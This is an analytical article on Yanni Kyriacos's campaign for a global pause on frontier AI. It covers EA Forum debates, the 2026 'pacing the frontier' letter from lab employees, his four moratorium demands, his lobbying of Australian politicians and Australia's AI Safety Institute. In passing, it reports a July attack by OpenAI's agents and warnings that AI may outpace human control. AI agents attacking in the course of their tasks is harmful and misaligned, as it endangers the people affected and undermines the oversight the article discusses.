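Kyriacos suspected that these objections didn't fully explain effective altruists' reluctance. Kyriacos wrote that people like to do what they are good at, and quietly ask themselves whether someone of high status would approve. Effective altruists are good at research and admire researchers, so Kyriacos worried that many of them found protests, and pause advocacy in general, "cringy and/or awkward", and overlooked what groups like PauseAI might achieve. In a comment, Kyriacos compared them to hammers that love nails and described protest as "the wrong type of nail".

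A reader replied that people who like action probably have the opposite bias, overrating protest and underrating research. The reply applies to Kyriacos, who came from marketing and concluded that the field needed more outreach. Kyriacos had advised everyone in AI safety, presumably including campaigners, to be "extremely skeptical" of their own motives.

There is some evidence on each side. Elmore said that she had met "snobby discouragement" on the Forum ever since she began working on a pause, and that funders had turned her down because protests weren't to their taste. This is one campaigner's account, given during a quarrel. But Forum readers have often upvoted posts about protest. In the Forum's listing of posts on an *AI moratorium*, "Why I'm doing PauseAI", from April 2024, has 147 points, and a post about an international protest in October 2023 has 136. Both scored far higher than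 anything Kyriacos wrote on the subject. These upvotes don't show whether funders were willing to support protests, though, which was part of Elmore's complaint.

Even if Kyriacos was right about the motives, Larks and Stein-Perlman could still be right about the pause. Someone who opposes protests out of embarrassment may also have a good argument that a partial pause would backfire. Kyriacos's suspicion is most useful as a reason for effective altruists to check whether they have examined advocacy as carefully as they examine research.

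### Will every reader become a pause advocate?

By late July 2024, Kyriacos predicted that "virtually every person reading this" would become a pause advocate within five years, and that the only question was which year. Three of those years remain, but enough has happened to see which way people are moving.

The biggest shift came in July 2026, when employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter warning that AI may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By one count, they made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

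The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", so that a slowdown becomes possible. It does not call for the slowdown itself, though people often describe it that way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks so many people signed partly because of this limited request and partly because the letter uses "pacing" instead of older words like "pause". Some signatories would go much further, but others would not. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who also signed is "not in favor of stopping". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter plays down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed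 this much about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it at once.

Neel Nanda, who had argued with Kyriacos about careers at AI companies, also signed, explaining that having the option of a change of pace was "obviously good". He had moved toward Kyriacos's position without becoming a pause advocate.

Amodei now supports slowing AI development but still rejects a pause. In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing the improvement of AI models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Under the plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part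 2*, proposed principles for legislation and called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Olle Häggström, who wants a full stop, thinks Anthropic is offering too little. Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and its offer to slowing down to 85.

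The evidence from the Forum is thin. When *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* asked readers in August 2025 what should happen, one commenter thought that effective altruists overstated the case for extinction risk. The commenter wanted only moderate regulation, but would be sympathetic to a pause after mass unemployment or a major disaster. On LessWrong, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* found a preference for a global pause now or soon, but only about 30 people had voted. Posts about a pause haven't become more popular. No post from 2026 in the moratorium listing has more than 49 points, though that may only mean that fewer people are voting.

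Whether the prediction is coming true depends on what Kyriacos meant by an advocate. If an advocate is anyone who would press Larks's button, most worried readers probably qualified in 2023, so there was little left to predict. If an advocate is someone who campaigns, nothing suggests that virtually every reader will be one by 2029. The most interesting reading, between these two, is that readers will come to say openly that governments should stop frontier development. That could still happen after a disaster, but so far many more people have come to support slowing down than stopping.

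## How far did Kyriacos go in calling for an actual halt?

On the EA Forum, Kyriacos called for a moratorium on frontier AI that would bind every country. In emails to Australian politicians, Kyriacos described the same danger and asked for a government body to work on it. Kyriacos thought the two requests belonged together because campaigners could win the government body soon while keeping the moratorium in people's minds.

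### Four demands

Kyriacos made four demands in about 16 months, most of them only a sentence or two long. The later dates are estimates.

| Written | What would stop | Who would impose it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Work on AI capabilities | Not stated | Proof that existential risk is below about 0.1% |
| By April 2024 | Capabilities work on frontier models | Not stated | Not stated |
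| By late July 2024 | Creation of superintelligent agents, worldwide | Not stated | A worldwide referendum or consensus |
| Around the end of 2024 | New models, and the use of existing ones | Not stated | Not stated |

The demands became broader but no more precise. Kyriacos put the first as a pointed question about why effective altruists weren't campaigning. The second was in effect a request for more campaigners. The pause it mentions covers only frontier models, so work on smaller ones could continue, and the 12-month review applied to the campaigning, not the pause.

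The moratorium covers the most countries. A ban on that scale would need a treaty, inspectors and penalties, none of which Kyriacos mentioned. But Kyriacos introduced it as a "catchphrase" about the best strategy for AI safety and put "something like" in front of it, so it is better read as a conviction than as a draft policy.

The last demand would interfere most with ordinary life. Since existing models could already transform society, Kyriacos wanted a pause to cover "implementation across use cases" as well as new models, and thought that controlling the supply of AI chips might no longer help much. A ban on use would have to reach hospitals, banks, schools and anyone who has downloaded a model, which nobody can recall, whereas a ban on training has to reach only a few companies with enormous data centres. Kyriacos called one of Google's AI tools "basically magic", so presumably didn't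 mean every use. A narrower rule, such as a regulator keeping AI agents out of particular jobs, would be far more practical. But Kyriacos didn't say which uses should stop, or whether people already relying on AI would have to give it up.

When Kyriacos asked readers to name the AI ability that would make them support a pause, Vladimir Nesov replied on LessWrong that a pause doesn't hold capabilities at the level people have already seen, so the threshold has to come well before the danger. The reply is kept in *All of yanni kyriacos's Comments + Replies*. Nesov thought that in a saner civilisation, GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, might have been the moment to stop improving chips and limit their production, much as governments limit centrifuges for enriching uranium. Nesov added that a pause must end, so its conditions have to respond to discoveries that make it unnecessary. The safety threshold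 of August 2023 does this, at least in principle, but a referendum does so only if someone can call another vote when the evidence changes.

### What Kyriacos asked politicians for

Kyriacos was clearer about who should act when writing to politicians. In the template email, from around early 2024, Kyriacos argued that companies wouldn't risk their competitive position by stopping voluntarily, so a government would have to impose a pause. A single government would also hesitate, because its country might fall behind, so the solution had to be international. Kyriacos complained that no proposal had seriously considered how to slow or prevent superintelligence, and warned that the last safe moment to act "could be very soon".

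In the email, Kyriacos asked the politician for a meeting and for "a national or regional AI safety body", but not to support a pause or raise one with other governments. Kyriacos compared the proposed body to those that deal with plane crashes and tsunamis. An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft, while a tsunami centre can only warn people. Kyriacos didn't say whether Australia needed a body that could halt AI development or one that could only warn about it, a difference that is crucial for a pause.

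Kyriacos also wrote that Australia had committed to such a body at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. This overstated the Bletchley declaration, which referred more loosely to developing governments' own capability. Australia made a clearer commitment at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024.

Kyriacos reported sending 21 emails and getting four meetings with politicians. Each politician agreed to do something small, such as emailing a colleague about an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and advises on its risks. The most senior, Australia's Assistant Minister for Defence, agreed to Kyriacos's request to write to the minister responsible for AI in favour of an institute. Kyriacos thought he also seemed to support keeping weapons under some human control. Kyriacos doesn't mention a pause in the account, or say whether the Assistant Minister sent the email.

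A reader compared this with the experience of Akash, an AI governance researcher who cold-emailed congressional staff and held 50 to 70 meetings in May and June 2023. Akash thought the staff were unusually keen to hear about AI at the time. So Kyriacos was probably right that politicians were easier to reach than most people in AI safety assumed, though a friendly meeting and a promise to forward an email commit a politician to very little.

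Kyriacos had planned to report again after 50 emails, but ten months after the Defence meeting the total was still 21. Kyriacos thought half an hour a day would be enough to do this work well, and would have done it if the Long-Term Future Fund grant had covered it. Linch, who worked on the fund but was not speaking for it, asked how much this constrained Kyriacos, saying it is usually bad if a grant steers people away from what they think is most useful. Linch said the fund probably couldn't pay for lobbying or anything close to it, but was keen to find another arrangement. Kyriacos replied with an email address.

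Kyriacos's "best theory" for why nobody with serious funding did this work was that effective altruists are drawn to spreadsheets and Google Docs. The exchange with Linch suggests another reason. Charities often face legal limits on lobbying, so even a sympathetic funder may have to say no.

### Something to buy now

Kyriacos used an idea from advertising to justify asking for less than a pause. In *The Long and the Short of It*, Les Binet and Peter Field argue that a company should run two streams of marketing, one that creates urgency to drive immediate sales and another that builds brand associations to drive sales years later. Kyriacos thought AI safety campaigners should likewise talk about "things people can buy now", which in Australia meant an AI safety institute, while keeping existential risk and a global pause in view. The only question, in this view, was what percentage of effort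 to give each.

Kyriacos didn't suggest a percentage. Binet and Field are best known for recommending about 60% for the long term, and the template email roughly fits that, since most of it is about superintelligence and only a short passage is about the new body.

The analogy has a weakness, though. A car company's two streams sell the same cars, and someone who buys one today may well buy another. An institute and a pause are different policies, and a government that has set up an institute may feel it has done enough. A minister who is asked for a pause can then point to the institute.

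There are also good reasons to start small. Governments can't negotiate limits on AI without people who can test it and explain the results, and an institute would employ such people. A modest request also attracts allies. Kyriacos and Greg Sadler, who runs Good Ancestors, met the president of the Australian Association of Voice Actors and found they shared worries about deepfakes, unemployment, legal liability and the speed of AI development. Kyriacos thought the association might support an institute. Getting it to support a worldwide moratorium would probably have been much harder.

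The British group ControlAI later asked politicians for more than Kyriacos had. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes how the group sent cold emails, as he did, but asked for binding regulation and talked openly about extinction and superintelligence, although some people had advised it to stick to current issues. In little more than a year it briefed over 150 lawmakers, and 112 backed the campaign. Their support isn't a law, and ControlAI's staff had far more time for this work than Kyriacos did. Still, the result suggests that he could have asked for both an institute and a treaty without losing the meeting.

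Asking for a halt can still backfire later. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz regrets having welcomed the 2023 open letter, because people have used it ever since to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI. But that letter publicly asked for an immediate pause, and a politician who hears about a possible future treaty in a private meeting has much less to mock.

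### The institute Australia got

By 2025 Kyriacos's smaller request had become a public campaign. Before that year's federal election, the coalition Australians for AI Safety published an open letter asking for an AI safety institute and an AI Act. Kyriacos had signed an earlier appeal from the coalition and gave a supporting statement for this one. Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) reports that hundreds of experts, public figures and other citizens signed the letter, which reached the new industry minister, Tim Ayres, on 14 May, his first day in the job. The signatories argued that Australia had to act on safety to seize AI's opportunities.

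Kyriacos's statement makes the same argument. According to the Forum post *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, Kyriacos wrote, "We're all excited about the potential opportunities of AI", and added that Australians are understandably hesitant to adopt AI while safety problems remain. A few months earlier, Kyriacos had wanted a pause to cover the use of AI as well as its development. The two views are compatible if the point is that people should use AI only once it is safe. But a government persuaded by the statement would want an institute so that people will use more AI.

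The government largely presented it this way. It announced the institute in late November 2025, and Ayres said that AI could revitalise industry if people adopted it "properly and safely". Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption* reports that when the institute opened on 2 June 2026, the government described public trust as essential to building a domestic AI industry.

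The government's National AI Plan gave Australia's AI Safety Institute about A$30 million. The institute lists its goals as testing new models, helping regulators respond to risks, and shaping AI development and international governance in Australia's interests. Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* adds that the institute would advise on where laws need updating and ensure that AI companies obey existing ones. None of this lets it halt the training of a model, and most companies that build frontier models are American or Chinese. A Forum user had raised this problem with Kyriacos about New Zealand, asking whether small countries aren't "price-takers" on AI regulation.

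The institute could still matter for a pause through its research and its work abroad. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre, the institute is studying what can go wrong when AI agents interact without supervision, and is working with CSIRO, the national science agency, on alignment. This research is much closer to Kyriacos's fears than the speeches about trust would suggest.

Campaigners didn't get the AI Act. The plan relied mainly on existing laws, and one academic quoted by Scimex (2025) complained that it "remains centred on investment and guidance" although the risks called for stronger regulation.

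On hearing that the industry department was setting up an AI advisory body, Kyriacos had forecast a 30% chance of an institute within nine months, 50% within 12 and 80% within 18. The forecast is undated. If Kyriacos made it around May 2024, when the federal budget funded such a body, the 18 months ended in November 2025, when the government announced the institute, about seven months before it opened. If Kyriacos made it late in 2024, both the announcement and the opening fell within the 18 months. Either way, the institute probably took longer than the 12 months to which Kyriacos had given a 50% chance.

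The reasoning behind the forecast was less accurate, because the government never set up the advisory body. Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) reported in December that the department had abandoned it, weeks after the institute was announced. Kyriacos had seen the body as a first step and had estimated a 75% chance that campaigners had brought it forward, perhaps by six months, before adding "I honestly have no clue".

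It is just as hard to say how much campaigners did for the institute. By late 2024 Australia belonged to an international network of AI safety institutes but had no institute of its own, and Sadler said during the 2025 campaign that Australia was the only signatory yet to meet its obligations. That embarrassment may have mattered more than four meetings, though the campaign helped to publicise it.

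Some campaigners see the institute as a step toward a pause. PauseAI's Australian branch counts it as the first of three main policy goals, with AI guardrails and an international treaty still to come. But the branch celebrated its 70th newsletter subscriber in January 2026, while Kyriacos's own group had passed 450 the year before. In Binet and Field's terms, Australian campaigners had made a quick sale but built very little brand. So far the institute looks useful in itself but shows little sign of leading to a pause.

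### Terms from other campaigns

PauseAI has specified much of what Kyriacos left out. It wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general models until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* proposes punishing countries that don't comply, normally with economic sanctions but in extreme cases perhaps with military force. PauseAI also wants governments to track sales of AI chips so that nobody can build a large model in secret. These proposals are alarming, and some readers will reject a pause because of them. But any moratorium that binds unwilling countries needs some means of enforcement, and Kyriacos's "international solution" doesn't include one.

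Kyriacos's moratorium is closer to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The Statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Kyriacos had asked for something similar more than a year earlier, but Kyriacos's wording would allow a public vote to end the moratorium while scientists still thought superintelligence was dangerous.

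Public buy-in is also an easier test than a worldwide referendum, because opinion polls could measure it. In a comment on the Statement, Greg Colbourn quoted a poll in which 64% of respondents thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The ban would stay in place for now on those figures. But the Statement doesn't specify how much support would be enough to lift it, or whether one country's public could decide for the rest.

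Both the Statement and Kyriacos's moratorium ban superintelligence itself, so a company could keep building stronger models as long as it claimed they were not yet superintelligent. PauseAI's version avoids much of this problem by stopping frontier training earlier.

### The script for relatives

On Australian Father's Day in September 2026, Kyriacos posted the script that Claude wrote for relatives. It describes the July attack by OpenAI's agents and then how quickly such systems are improving. In it, the reader says "I'm not saying this to frighten anyone" and explains why the work feels important.

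The script doesn't ask the relatives to do anything. It presents the AI company employees' letter as a call to slow down, but it doesn't itself call for a pause or a treaty, or suggest emailing a politician. This may be sensible at a family lunch. It also fits the long-term half of Kyriacos's marketing plan, which is to keep a danger in people's minds until they can do something about it.

A call for a global moratorium was on Kyriacos's EA Forum profile in early 2025 and LessWrong profile in 2026. People often leave old lines on their profiles, so this is weak evidence of how strongly Kyriacos still holds the view.
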